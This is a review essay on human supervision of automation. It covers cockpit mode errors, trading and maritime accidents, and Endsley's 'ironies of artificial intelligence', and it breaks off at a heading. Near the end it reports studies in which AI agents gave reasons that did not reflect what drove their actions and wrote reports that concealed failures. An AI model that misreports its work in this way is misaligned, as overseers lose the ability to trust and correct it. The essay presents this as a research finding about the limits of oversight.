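In a 1980 paper, Earl Wiener and Curry asked whether cockpit automation had already gone too far. Wiener later spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported that pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. Among pilots with more than a year on the 757, about 55 per cent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. He summed up their questions as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

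Wiener's most influential finding was that the automation's effect on workload depended on the phase of flight. In cruise, where pilots already had little to do, it took over most of their remaining work. Near an airport, where controllers change their instructions at short notice, it could add work because pilots had to reprogram the computer. Wiener called this "clumsy automation". In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, a short summary of the research, he also noted that crews spent less time looking outside in the busy airspace around airports, and that workload might go up or down.

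In the Boeing 767, by contrast, workload was almost always noticeably lower than in the older 737. This finding came from 73 flights in which pilots rated their workload and researchers recorded heart rates (Flight Safety Foundation, 1992). However, automation that relieved the pilot who was flying could increase the other pilot's work. Clumsy automation is therefore better understood as a problem of timing and of who does the work than as a general increase in workload.

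Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University wanted to know what caused the surprises, so they sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline and asked for specific incidents. Of the 135 who replied, 67 per cent said that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent said that there were modes or features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods regarded this as basically a replication of Wiener's result, though the second figure is more than twice his. Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with incidents to report may have been more likely to do so, so the incidents are more informative than the percentages.

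In one of them, a controller had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not corrected the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have started down. By the time the pilots worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. The computer then descended at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. Automatic control of climbs and descents produced the most reports of any category, and 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Another 54 were about keyboard entries that were rejected because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software.

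Of the pilots who had never flown a glass cockpit before the 737-300, 54 per cent said there were modes or features they did not understand, compared with 11 per cent of those who had. The second group had only 19 pilots, but the gap suggests that experience resolved some of the trouble. Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews during their training for the aircraft. The crews quickly mastered the standard procedures, but late in the course they still had trouble in unusual situations that required them to understand how the parts of the system worked together.

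For a third study, 20 pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300 and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built the flight around the problems from the survey and asked the pilots questions during it. Fewer than six had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. More than 14 had difficulty with seven other tasks, most of which required them to anticipate a mode or explain how the system behaved.

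One question was how the pilots would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles are still driving the engines towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the system, the levers move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Some might have noticed the levers moving in time if they had been carrying out the procedure rather than describing it. But when the simulator lost the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the indications had vanished from the display they were looking at.

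At low altitude, the experienced pilots nearly always used the simple panel, because typing into the computer kept their heads down. At 29,000 feet, where they had time to spare, most of them programmed the computer. They therefore avoided the sophisticated functions when they were busiest, which agrees with Wiener.

Sarter and Woods later collected more accounts of surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation could do more on its own. The pilots said it took actions they had not expected and failed to take others they had expected. More capable automation had not eliminated the surprises, which counts against the half of Norman's advice that called for making automation more capable. He could reply that the A320's automation had become more powerful without becoming able to keep the crew informed.

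### A mode error at Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg. The crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. Pilots set the A320's descent with a single knob, which controlled either the angle or the vertical speed, depending on the mode. The window above the knob showed "-3.3" for a 3.3-degree descent in angle mode and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet a minute in vertical speed mode.

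The two settings produce very different rates of descent. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft travels about 14,200 feet a minute, so a 3.3-degree descent loses 14,200 × tan 3.3°, or about 820 feet a minute. The A320 descended at roughly 3,300 feet a minute, four times as fast, and struck a wooded ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

French investigators could not establish for certain why the aircraft descended so fast. They thought it rather probable that the crew had confused the two modes or set the wrong value. If the crew confused the modes, they made a mode error in the strict sense, an action that would have been right in one mode but was wrong in the active one. Airbus later changed the window to display vertical speed in four digits.

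This accident is a better example of what Norman wanted to fix than his own 747 case, because only a decimal point and a small label distinguished a normal descent from a fatal one. Other instruments showed the crew how fast they were losing height, but they were busy lining up with the runway and preparing to land, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. The pilots were working hard, unlike the bored supervisor usually described, and the automation followed its settings.

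### The FAA reviews of 1996 and 2013

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a general review after another mode-related accident. In April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was landing at Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer accidentally triggered the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up. The aircraft stalled, and 264 people died.

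The FAA published its findings in 1996. The journalist David Learmount reported that the team found pilots too often had a "limited understanding" of what the automation could do and how it behaved. Pilots disagreed widely about which modes suited which phase of flight and whether to switch the automation off in unusual situations. The team also criticised training and the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design. It gave mode confusion as the prime example of a vulnerability and, in Learmount's account, called for solutions that addressed the whole system rather than one problem at a time.

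In an interim judgement quoted by Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a later joint working group of the FAA and industry saw "major improvements" over the previous decade in design, training and operational use, but said incident reports suggested that crews still had difficulty with the automation. In its final report of 2013, the group again found errors in selecting and understanding modes. It gave more prominence than the 1996 team to weaknesses in manual flying and to pilots who relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene. AIN's *Working Group Outlines Recommendations for Human-automation Interaction* (2014) summarised the message that pilots had come to rely on cockpit technology but must know how to make it work for them in difficult situations.

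In 2013 the FAA began to require that equipment in new airliner designs behave predictably and unambiguously and let the crew intervene. This partly filled the gap in the rules that the 1996 team had criticised. Because the requirement applied to new designs, it could not have affected the incidents that the working group studied. The two reviews therefore show that mode confusion persisted through 17 years of better training and piecemeal redesign, but not how much of it would remain in a cockpit designed from the start to prevent it.

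### Which problems were new

| Problem in the glass cockpit | In Bainbridge's paper | New? |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot hides a developing fault | Automatic control can camouflage failure | No |
| A pilot takes over without a current picture of the flight | The operator lacks working storage | No |
| Pilots make mistakes when they program the system | A brief mention, citing Wiener and Curry | No, but far more common |
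| Automation helps least when pilots are busiest | Taking away easy tasks can make the hard ones harder | In part; Wiener added the timing |
| Pilots lose track of the active mode | One remark, that people must know which tasks the computer is handling | Yes |
| The mode changes without a command | Nothing | Yes |

The last two problems differ from Bainbridge's ironies in more than their technology. Her operator watches an automatic system and must take over when it fails, whereas a pilot who makes a mode error is instructing a system that is working as designed. Sarter and Woods made this point when they wrote that discussions of automation usually concentrate on the change from automatic to manual control, but their pilots had most trouble moving between levels of automatic control. Automation also created the task of keeping track of modes, while Bainbridge's leftover tasks were the ones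 designers had not automated.

Mode errors still fit Bainbridge's definition of an irony, since designers added modes to give pilots more flexibility but also gave them more to keep track of. Norman's explanation accounts for these errors, while hers, which depend on disuse and idleness, do not. A pilot can be well practised, alert and busy, and still act wrongly because the display does not make the active mode obvious.

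### The backup role

Feedback is a weaker remedy for the older problems. A better display could prevent many surprises by showing a pilot which mode is active or that the autopilot is near its limit, but the pilot would still be there mainly to deal with whatever the automation cannot handle. Norman's own reasoning implies this, since he wrote that equipment that never failed would need neither feedback nor a human operator.

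Better feedback also does not answer Bainbridge's objection that people are asked to check a system installed because it does the job better than they do. It helps most when a person with the right information can judge the answer, as the China Airlines captain could have done if he had known the position of the control wheel. It helps less when the computer is weighing more factors than anyone can follow. If Bainbridge was right about working storage, a pilot who has only been watching will still need time to catch up, even with an excellent display. None of the glass cockpit studies described here compared an improved display with regular hands-on control, so they cannot establish how much of the takeover problem better feedback would remove.

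Automation surprises are mostly harmless, which limits how much better displays can improve safety. According to *Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, a pilot has about three a year, and fewer than a tenth of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Pilots usually notice and recover, so they often succeed as a backup to the automation. The harder cases are the rare ones in which a pilot has stopped paying attention because the automation has been right for so long.

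In a later essay on automated cars, Norman recalled his 1990 paper as an argument that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people who supervise it learn to be complacent. The paper had said little about complacency and a great deal about feedback. By then he objected to having people serve as backups at all, and thought it a mistake for states such as California to rely on a trained driver who sits at the controls, ready to take over.

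## The case that the ironies persist: the reviews of 2012 and 2017

Around the thirtieth anniversary of Bainbridge's paper, researchers began to ask whether engineers had resolved her ironies. In the two best-known reviews, they concluded that engineers had not. Gordon Baxter of the University of St Andrews and three colleagues presented theirs at a conference on cognitive ergonomics in Edinburgh in August 2012. Barry Strauch, an accident investigator at the NTSB, published his online in 2017 and in print in 2018. Baxter's team and Strauch accept that machines have become more reliable, but argue that people still have to step in when the machines fail and that companies still do not prepare them for it.

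### Reliable systems that still need people

Baxter and colleagues reviewed the original ironies and looked for them in published cases from aviation, financial trading and cloud computing. They found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. They argued that the more people depend on technology and push it to its limits, the more they need skilled and practised operators as a "last line of defence" against inevitable failures. Even a system that works 99.999 per cent of the time, a level that Baxter and Cartlidge considered achievable, fails for about five minutes a year.

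The 2012 review also described a new irony in cloud computing, where companies rent computer power instead of buying machines. Cheaper computing should make systems more dependable because a company can afford more spare capacity, but it can make them less dependable if developers use it to bypass the company's procedures. The example fits Bainbridge's definition of an irony but has little to do with her subject, since the trouble comes from low prices and weak management, and nobody is watching an automatic system or taking over from one.

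Finance is closer to her subject. In their 2013 paper, Baxter and Cartlidge examined high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second to profit from tiny differences in price. Traders once made these decisions themselves. They now choose the strategies, watch the results and try to work out what happened when something goes wrong, which is in effect supervisory control. A person needs 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple light or sound, while the fastest systems could execute a trade in about 10 microseconds. A computer could make 15,000 to 20,000 trades in the time a trader takes to react. The trader can check them only in summary and after the fact, so the task Bainbridge called "impossible" is more literally impossible here than it was in a chemical plant.

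Traders' knowledge also goes out of date in a way that Bainbridge did not discuss. The operators she described forgot a process that changed little, whereas trading firms typically introduced new algorithms every few weeks. Practice on an earlier system may therefore be of limited use to traders.

One piece of evidence in the 2013 paper comes from a laboratory. In March 2012 Cartlidge and his colleague Dave Cliff ran experiments in which people traded against software agents in a simple artificial market. In the first round, a programming error made the agents trade at prices far from the market's natural level. Nobody noticed the error until the researchers analysed the data afterwards. This is a single incident, but the researchers had built the market themselves, and it was far simpler than a real one.

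### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Baxter and Cartlidge's example of failure at a single firm is Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 45 minutes. The cause was still in doubt when they wrote, but they favoured a conjecture by Nanex, a market-data analysis company, that Knight had accidentally released its test software along with a new trading program. The test software would have bought at the higher of two prices and sold at the lower, losing the difference every time. Baxter and Cartlidge also mentioned a rival theory, that Knight's computers had made $5 billion of purchases in 20 minutes instead of five weeks.

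The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave a different explanation that October. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

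In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused Power Peg's on-off flag. A technician copied it to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last. On that server the flag still switched on Power Peg, and nothing could switch it off any longer. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which turned them into millions. Knight traded 397 million shares. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold a further $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

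Nanex was right that Knight was running software it had never meant to use, but wrong about which software it was and how it got there. The SEC's account is much better supported, because the SEC could trace the error from server to server, while Nanex had inferred its explanation from trading records.

The corrected story contains several of Bainbridge's ironies. The most obvious is that designers introduce errors of their own, a claim for which she had no published data. Monitoring also failed. Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight's main tool for watching risk raised no alarms and did not display traders' limits, so a person had to know each limit and notice when a number passed it.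 The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up as the market opened. Their technicians then had to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Bainbridge had predicted that operators who must act quickly will act on minimal information, and Knight's technicians made the problem worse by doing so.

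The case gives less support to the argument about speed. Baxter and Cartlidge stress that no trader can keep up with the computers, but Knight's staff had 45 minutes to act after the opening, and emails had been arriving for 90 minutes before it. They needed a diagnosis, or permission to disconnect the router without one, and Knight had no procedure for when to do so. The SEC thought that several measures would have helped, including a second technician to check the installation and an automatic block on further orders once the firm's exposure passed a limit. Neither measure requires the highly skilled last line of defence that Baxter and his colleagues recommended in 2012.

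### The flash crash of 2010

A machine was also the last safeguard in Baxter and Cartlidge's largest example. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares, already down by more than 300 points that day, fell another 600 in five minutes, then recovered most of those 600 points over the next 20 minutes. Some shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000. In one 14-second period, computers bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts, mostly back and forth among themselves, for a net change of only 200.

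Regulators concluded that a mutual fund had sold an exceptionally large number of these contracts and that high-frequency traders had then made the fall worse. Baxter and Cartlidge disputed this explanation, again citing an analysis by Nanex, so their view of the cause deserves some caution. Prices steadied only after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds.

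People then had to decide which of the afternoon's trades should stand. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from the last price before the crash, a threshold that Baxter and Cartlidge call arbitrary. They proposed automatic pauses for individual failures but some human control over any decision to close a whole market. Bainbridge would probably have agreed, since she too wanted machines to handle failures that develop within seconds.

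### Strauch's argument

Strauch gives a general reason why the ironies should last, as well as examples. His premise is that no developer can credibly promise a system free of unforeseen faults, now or in the near future. Regulators, companies and the public will therefore demand that people remain available as a backup. But people make mistakes, and their interaction with automation causes more. Strauch concludes that the ironies "will not be resolved".

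Few engineers would dispute Strauch's starting point, that machines are fallible. His inference that they therefore need a human backup is weaker, because a backup can also be automatic, as it was in Chicago. His claim about what the public will demand is a forecast, which may hold for airliners but not for other machines. His argument is therefore most convincing for systems that nobody can safely stop, such as an aircraft in flight.

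Even where all its premises hold, the argument establishes only that some problem will remain, not how large it will be or how far regular manual practice and better design could shrink it. Strauch partly accepts this. He suggests it may be more reasonable to ask how well industry has addressed the ironies, and he acknowledges that accidents have become rarer. His case that the ironies remain serious therefore rests on the accidents he describes.

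### The Crown Princess

Strauch's most detailed example is the cruise ship *Crown Princess*, which left Port Canaveral, Florida, on the afternoon of 18 July 2006 with 4,545 people on board. The ship had been in service for about a month. According to the NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008), the crew switched on the autopilot at 15:01 and the ship began to swing to either side of its course, which led the captain to say, "We're wandering all over the place."

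The autopilot's setting for sea conditions was at a level meant for rough water although the day was calm, which allowed the ship to stray further before the autopilot corrected her. Another setting limited how far the rudders could turn. When an alarm sounded because the rudders had reached this limit, the staff captain (the second in command) raised it from 5° to 10° but did not change the sea setting. The ship was also travelling at about 20 knots with only 26 feet of water under her keel, which made her steering unpredictable. The captain handed over to the second officer at 15:18, and the captain and staff captain left the bridge four minutes later with the ship still wandering.

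At 15:24 the second officer saw the rate-of-turn indicator glowing red to show a fast turn to port. He disconnected the autopilot and took the wheel.

| Time | Second officer's wheel order |
|---|---|
| 15:24:11 | 10° to port, although he meant to turn to starboard |
| 15:24:18 | 10° to starboard |
| 15:24:26 | 30° to port |
| 15:24:42 | 10° to starboard |
| 15:24:45 | 30° to starboard |
| 15:24:49 | 35° to port |
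| 15:24:50 | 45° to port |
| 15:24:59 | 5° to starboard |
| 15:25:00 | Wheel to the centre |

The rudders moved at about 3° a second. They would have needed about 22 seconds to swing from 30° on one side to 35° on the other, but he ordered both positions within four seconds. The ship took even longer to respond. It leaned over to about 24°, throwing people, furniture and water from the swimming pools across the decks. The accident injured 298 people, 14 of them seriously.

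Strauch quotes Bainbridge's warning that an operator who takes over "may set the process into oscillation", which describes this minute almost exactly. Like Attwood's papermaker, the second officer corrected again before his last correction had taken effect, but he had seconds between corrections instead of the papermaker's half hour.

Her explanation for the oscillation, faded skill, fits less well. The second officer had come from a ship that sailed mostly in Alaskan waters, where crews usually steered by hand, and the NTSB found that no deficiency in his training or background could explain his steering. It could not determine whether his hand slipped on the first turn or he misread the situation. After that turn he was under severe stress, which alone might have caused the later ones.

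It is also uncertain how far out of the loop the second officer was. Strauch writes that he believed the ship was settled on her course when he took over. But according to the NTSB, he said he had noticed the excessive turning earlier and had asked whether the captain wanted to go back to hand steering. Investigators could not confirm the exchange from the bridge recording. If it took place, he knew that something was wrong with the steering but not which settings were causing it.

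The two captains' mistakes were more like those of glass-cockpit pilots than those of Bainbridge's operators, who had little to do but monitor. The captains were busy with the automation, and it did what they had told it to do.

### A pipeline and an airliner

On the evening of 25 July 2010 an oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge split open in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. Its operators, in Edmonton, Alberta, were finishing a planned shutdown. Alarms consistent with a rupture soon appeared on their screens. According to Strauch, they blamed column separation, a gap that can form in the oil where a pipeline rises and falls with the land, and that operators usually close by pumping in more oil. They restarted the line twice, and the NTSB calculated that these restarts accounted for 81 per cent of the 843,444 gallons spilled. Canada's National Energy Board recorded that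 they learned of the rupture at 11:17 the next morning, more than 17 hours after it happened, when someone rang the control room's emergency line.

Strauch connects the case to Bainbridge's point that calling a supervisor does not help if the supervisor is out of practice too. The operators asked for help, but their supervisors accepted the wrong diagnosis. A subordinate became the team's leader in practice because his theory seemed to explain the readings. Simulator training had become so routine that it had not prepared the operators for a rupture like this one.

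The NTSB more broadly blamed "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge, including poor training in the control room. But the pipe broke because the company had left six crack-like defects unrepaired after assessing them in 2005, a failure unrelated to automation. Bainbridge's argument about fading knowledge may help to explain the 17-hour delay, but not the rupture. Her argument about attention explains little, since the alarms worked and the operators responded to them. The spill would have been about a fifth of the size if they had left the line shut.

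The loss of Air France flight 447 comes closer to the takeover that Bainbridge had in mind. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit, leaving two copilots at the controls. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), French investigators concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode called alternate law. The investigators also found "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The aircraft fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, AeroSafety World (2012) reported, and all 228 people on board died.

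The disagreement between the speed readings was temporary, so how the crew handled the takeover mattered more than the original fault. Two pilots who had been supervising a quiet flight suddenly had to fly by hand with instruments that had just become unreliable. Strauch argues that so many speed and stall warnings sounded at once that they hindered the crew's diagnosis, and that practising one failure in a simulator may not prepare a pilot for a similar but different one. Both points count against Bainbridge's remedies, since she had recommended alarms and simulators, although she knew that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. We cannot tell from the accident alone whether the copilots had lost the skill they needed or had never acquired it.

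### The ironies Strauch added

Bainbridge argued that automation erodes operators' skills, and Strauch adds that it can also hide the fact that an operator never had them. In January 1994 a Jetstream 41, a small turboprop airliner, crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio. Its autopilot could fly a precise path to the runway, but the pilots had to control the speed by hand. The captain had failed his first test both as a first officer and as a captain, each time because he had trouble with instrument approaches. At another airline only about 2 per cent of pilots failed such tests. The captain usually let the autopilot fly the approach, and for at least 90 days before the accident he had landed in good visibility, which made the speed easier to judge. On the night of the accident, in cloud and light snow, he watched the flight path and let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled.

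The mechanism is plausible, but this case is an imperfect example of it. Examiners had twice caught and recorded the captain's weakness. The airline retrained him, passed him at the second attempt and gave him the job. His employer therefore knew about the original problem, although automation may have hidden how little he had improved.

Strauch's next irony is that automation can turn a small error into a disaster. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A310 approaching Kathmandu, Nepal, had trouble extending the wing flaps. They broke off the approach, as the rules required, and fixed the problem. The crew and the air traffic controllers then struggled to understand each other about the route back. While the pilots searched the flight computer for the navigation points they needed, the aircraft flew past where it should have turned and crashed into the mountains.

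In 1995 the captain of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, heard "cleared to Cali" as "cleared direct to Cali" and programmed the computer accordingly. The computer deleted the points in between. When the controller asked the crew to report passing one of these points, they could not find it, and the aircraft went off course while they looked. They had turned back towards Cali by hand when they hit a mountain.

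In both cases the pilots used the automation to solve a problem that their own use of it had helped to create. Strauch thinks it possible, even likely, that crews of less automated aircraft would have caught these errors, because those crews had to work out their position for themselves. This is hard to accept without comparing the two groups, since crews without flight computers also flew into mountains before ground proximity warnings made such accidents rarer.

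He also describes three accidents in which pilots did not watch their airspeed because they had left it to the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed.

| Accident | Speed, by Strauch's figures | What the autothrottle was doing |
|---|---|---|
| DC-10, New York, February 1984 | 30 knots too fast at touchdown | Malfunctioning, as it had on recent flights |
| Boeing 737, Amsterdam, February 2009 | 37 knots too slow | Malfunctioning |
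| Boeing 777, San Francisco, July 2013 | About 20 knots too slow | Working as designed, in a mode that did not control speed |

The DC-10 ran off the end of the runway, causing only minor injuries. Nine people died at Amsterdam and three at San Francisco. Strauch regards the pilots' errors as identical. He finds the repetition alarming because airlines and regulators study accident reports closely, and he concludes that experience with an error does not necessarily prevent it from happening again.

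The pilots made the same omission, but for different reasons. The San Francisco crew lost track of a mode. By Strauch's account, neither they nor their airline's instructors knew that the autothrottle could stop controlling the speed in this way, and only a small label on a display showed that it had. A clearer warning might well have prevented their accident, as Norman's argument about feedback suggests. The New York crew relied too much on equipment with a history of faults, which is closer to ordinary complacency. Three such accidents in 29 years, among hundreds of millions of airline landings, are also compatible with considerable learning.

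The maritime evidence for the same conclusion is better. In 1995 another cruise ship, the *Royal Majesty*, ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles off course. A loose antenna cable had cut off her satellite position, and the officers did not notice that the equipment was only estimating where she was. The NTSB asked the US Coast Guard to press for international rules on training officers to use such systems. The Coast Guard refused in 1998, arguing that existing standards would prevent similar accidents if crews followed them. The *Crown Princess* had a later model of the same manufacturer's navigation system when she heeled over in 2006, and her officers were still not required to take a course in it.

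Strauch draws his last two ironies largely from the *Crown Princess*. Designers supply more functions than operators can master in their training, so operators can qualify without the expertise to run their equipment. The manual for the ship's navigation system was 293 pages long, and the sea setting alone had ten levels. The captain had taken a three-day course in the system nine years earlier. According to Strauch, the bridge recording shows the captain trying to learn about the system from the staff captain, who did not understand the settings either. Strauch found similar gaps in aviation, where the FAA's 2013 review reported that many pilots "train themselves" on the automation during ordinary flights.

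These two ironies are the best supported of those Strauch added, because they do not depend on guessing what a crew would have done in a simpler ship or aircraft. To address them, he proposes that designers should have to show that each additional function improves operators' performance.

### Choosing cases that went wrong

Baxter and colleagues concede that they relied on published or reported cases and so could not determine how widespread the problems were. The same limitation applies to Strauch, who describes a dozen accidents but no comparable set of successful takeovers. His examples show that the ironies have not disappeared, but not that automation leaves operators worse prepared than they were in 1983 or that its problems outweigh the errors it prevents. Those claims would require a count of the occasions when people took over without incident.

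Such counts hardly exist, as the *Crown Princess* investigation shows. Cruise lines did not have to report minor heeling incidents to the government or to the equipment makers. The manufacturer listed 12 incidents and accidents since 1995. The NTSB gathered information on 13, only nine of which were on the manufacturer's list, and one cruise line supplied a further 23 minor ones. There was no register of the times an officer had switched off a wandering autopilot and steadied the ship.

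Bainbridge's ironies are also so broad that almost any accident involving automation will fit at least one. A crew may react clumsily because it has lost its skill, react late because it has stopped paying attention, or choose the wrong remedy because it doesn't understand the state of the process. Matching an accident to an irony afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the ironies persist, unless the analysis also rules out other explanations. Strauch seldom attempts this, and the *Crown Princess* and Marshall accidents both fit Bainbridge's account less well once their other causes are included.

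Strauch took part in four of the investigations he cites: the China Airlines 747 upset, the *Crown Princess*, Marshall and, in support of the Colombian authorities, Cali. The programme in the NTSB's *Board Meeting Presentations* (2008) lists him as the presenter of the human factors findings on the *Crown Princess*. He knew these cases better than almost any other reviewer could, but when his tribute and an NTSB report agree about why a crew failed, they may not be two independent judgements. His retelling is also not always exact. He writes that the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 sounded an alert and disconnected itself at its limit, but the NTSB found that the captain had disconnected it. His version makes the accident look more like a sudden takeover than it was.

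Some of the research Strauch cites avoids the problem of selection. Larsson and colleagues put drivers in a simulator and had another car cut in front of them. Drivers of highly automated cars, even those who had used the technology before, took considerably longer to brake than drivers in manual control. Strand and colleagues found that drivers responded more slowly to sudden braking ahead as the degree of automation increased. These experiments had comparison groups, and the researchers did not select drivers for past failures. But the drivers lacked the training of a pilot or control room operator, so the size of the delay may be quite different in the settings Bainbridge wrote about.

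## The case that the pattern is wider than automation: the reviews of 2023 and 2024

Baxter's team and Strauch asked whether Bainbridge's ironies had persisted. Two later reviews applied her form of argument to new subjects. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, described five ironies of artificial intelligence in a special issue of the journal *Ergonomics* on automation, AI and robotics, which marked the fortieth anniversary of Bainbridge's paper. In December 2024, Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker applied the argument to human factors itself, the discipline in which her paper had become a standard text.

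### Endsley on artificial intelligence

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argued that Bainbridge's warnings apply equally to AI, because people who have to work with a system and correct its mistakes will lose skill and awareness whether its behaviour comes from written rules or machine learning. As evidence that the old problems persist, she cited a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with the automation. She also drew on her own "automation conundrum", the disputed claim that people become less able to take over as automation becomes more extensive and reliable.

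The first irony she added is that AI is still not very intelligent. She described the chatbots of early 2023 as excellent mimics that rephrased stored information, predicted likely next words and sometimes made things up. The Go-playing program AlphaGo could beat people, but only in the closed world of a board game. She also argued that machine learning had no model of cause and effect, so it could not reliably foresee events or handle situations outside its training.

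This description is out of date. The AI systems of late 2026 solve research problems that no person had solved and carry out long tasks by themselves, which a mimic could not do. Endsley listed improvements in AI as the remedy for this irony, although she repeated it in her 2024 interview with the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority. The irony also involves no reversal, since a machine that falls short of its makers' hopes is only a disappointment. Bainbridge had avoided this kind of claim. She noticed that attempts to relieve operators' limited capacity were pushing computers to the limits of theirs, but thought it rash to call this an irony, because "technology has a way of catching up with such remarks".

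The claim still matters to Endsley's argument because it explains why people must remain involved. *Automating the practice of science* points out that the paradox assumes imperfect automation and would disappear if automation were flawless. But AI can be intelligent and still make mistakes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a system that generates its answers by probability cannot reach an error rate of zero in the high-risk fields the paper considers. Endsley's other four ironies require only that AI still makes mistakes. Each holds that people get worse at some part of supervising AI as the AI gets better, so progress alone does not refute them.

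### Explanations that need checking

The most direct of these claims is that people understand a system less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. People rely on a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works, to decide where to look and what to expect. Programmers wrote the rules for conventional automation, even if few pilots knew them all. Machine learning produces no readable rules, and even a system's developers often do not know which features of a situation it responds to. Users must build their mental models from experience, so the models go out of date if the system keeps learning. Endsley cited a finding by Druce and colleagues that people readily form very inaccurate models of AI and resist correction.

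Language models can now describe in plain words what they are doing, which no autopilot of the 1980s could. Norman wanted something like this when he asked for the running commentary of an experienced crew. But the commentary may not be true. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which AI agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. It also describes experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. An explanation helps only if it is accurate, and checking that may take as much work as checking the agent's actions.

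Endsley thought explanations would help people learn about a system beforehand, but that someone who must act within seconds has no time to read one. For these cases she recommended displays that show what the system perceives, what it expects and how well it is performing. Two reviews of the research had found that such displays improve situation awareness.

### Knowing when to pay attention

People can manage an unreliable machine by watching it more closely when they expect trouble. To do this, they must know when they understand the situation poorly, and Endsley doubts that they do. Her review of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their situation awareness agreed very poorly with objective measures. She argues that AI makes the problem worse because it works in more situations than older automation, which lets attention drift further, and because its opacity makes it harder for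 people to realise what they have missed.

Endsley supported this with a study of Tesla drivers, in which 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness and 45 per cent reported more complacency. These percentages do not show how many drivers gave both answers. She also conceded that the drivers who reported better awareness may have been partly right, because a driver who is not steering can look around more. In her view, awareness becomes more variable, and drivers cannot tell when it is low.

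Later experiments on self-assessment disagree. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes one in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of a language model. They scored about three points above a reference baseline but overestimated their own scores by about four points. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their results on a six-question test and on average underestimated them, by 0.93 of a question in the group without AI and 0.53 in a group that had used it. The differences between conditions were not significant, and AI did not significantly affect how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. People may find it especially hard to judge work they have done with an AI, because they cannot easily tell whose ability produced the result.

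People do adjust when they can see a machine fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people work with an AI that drew diagrams, and induced errors at a rate of 10, 30 or 50 per cent. People who saw more errors used the AI less, which is the kind of adaptation that Endsley expected AI to undermine. However, even the most reliable version failed one time in ten, so the experiment did not include the kind of system her argument concerns, one that fails too rarely for people to learn caution.

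### Errors that look right

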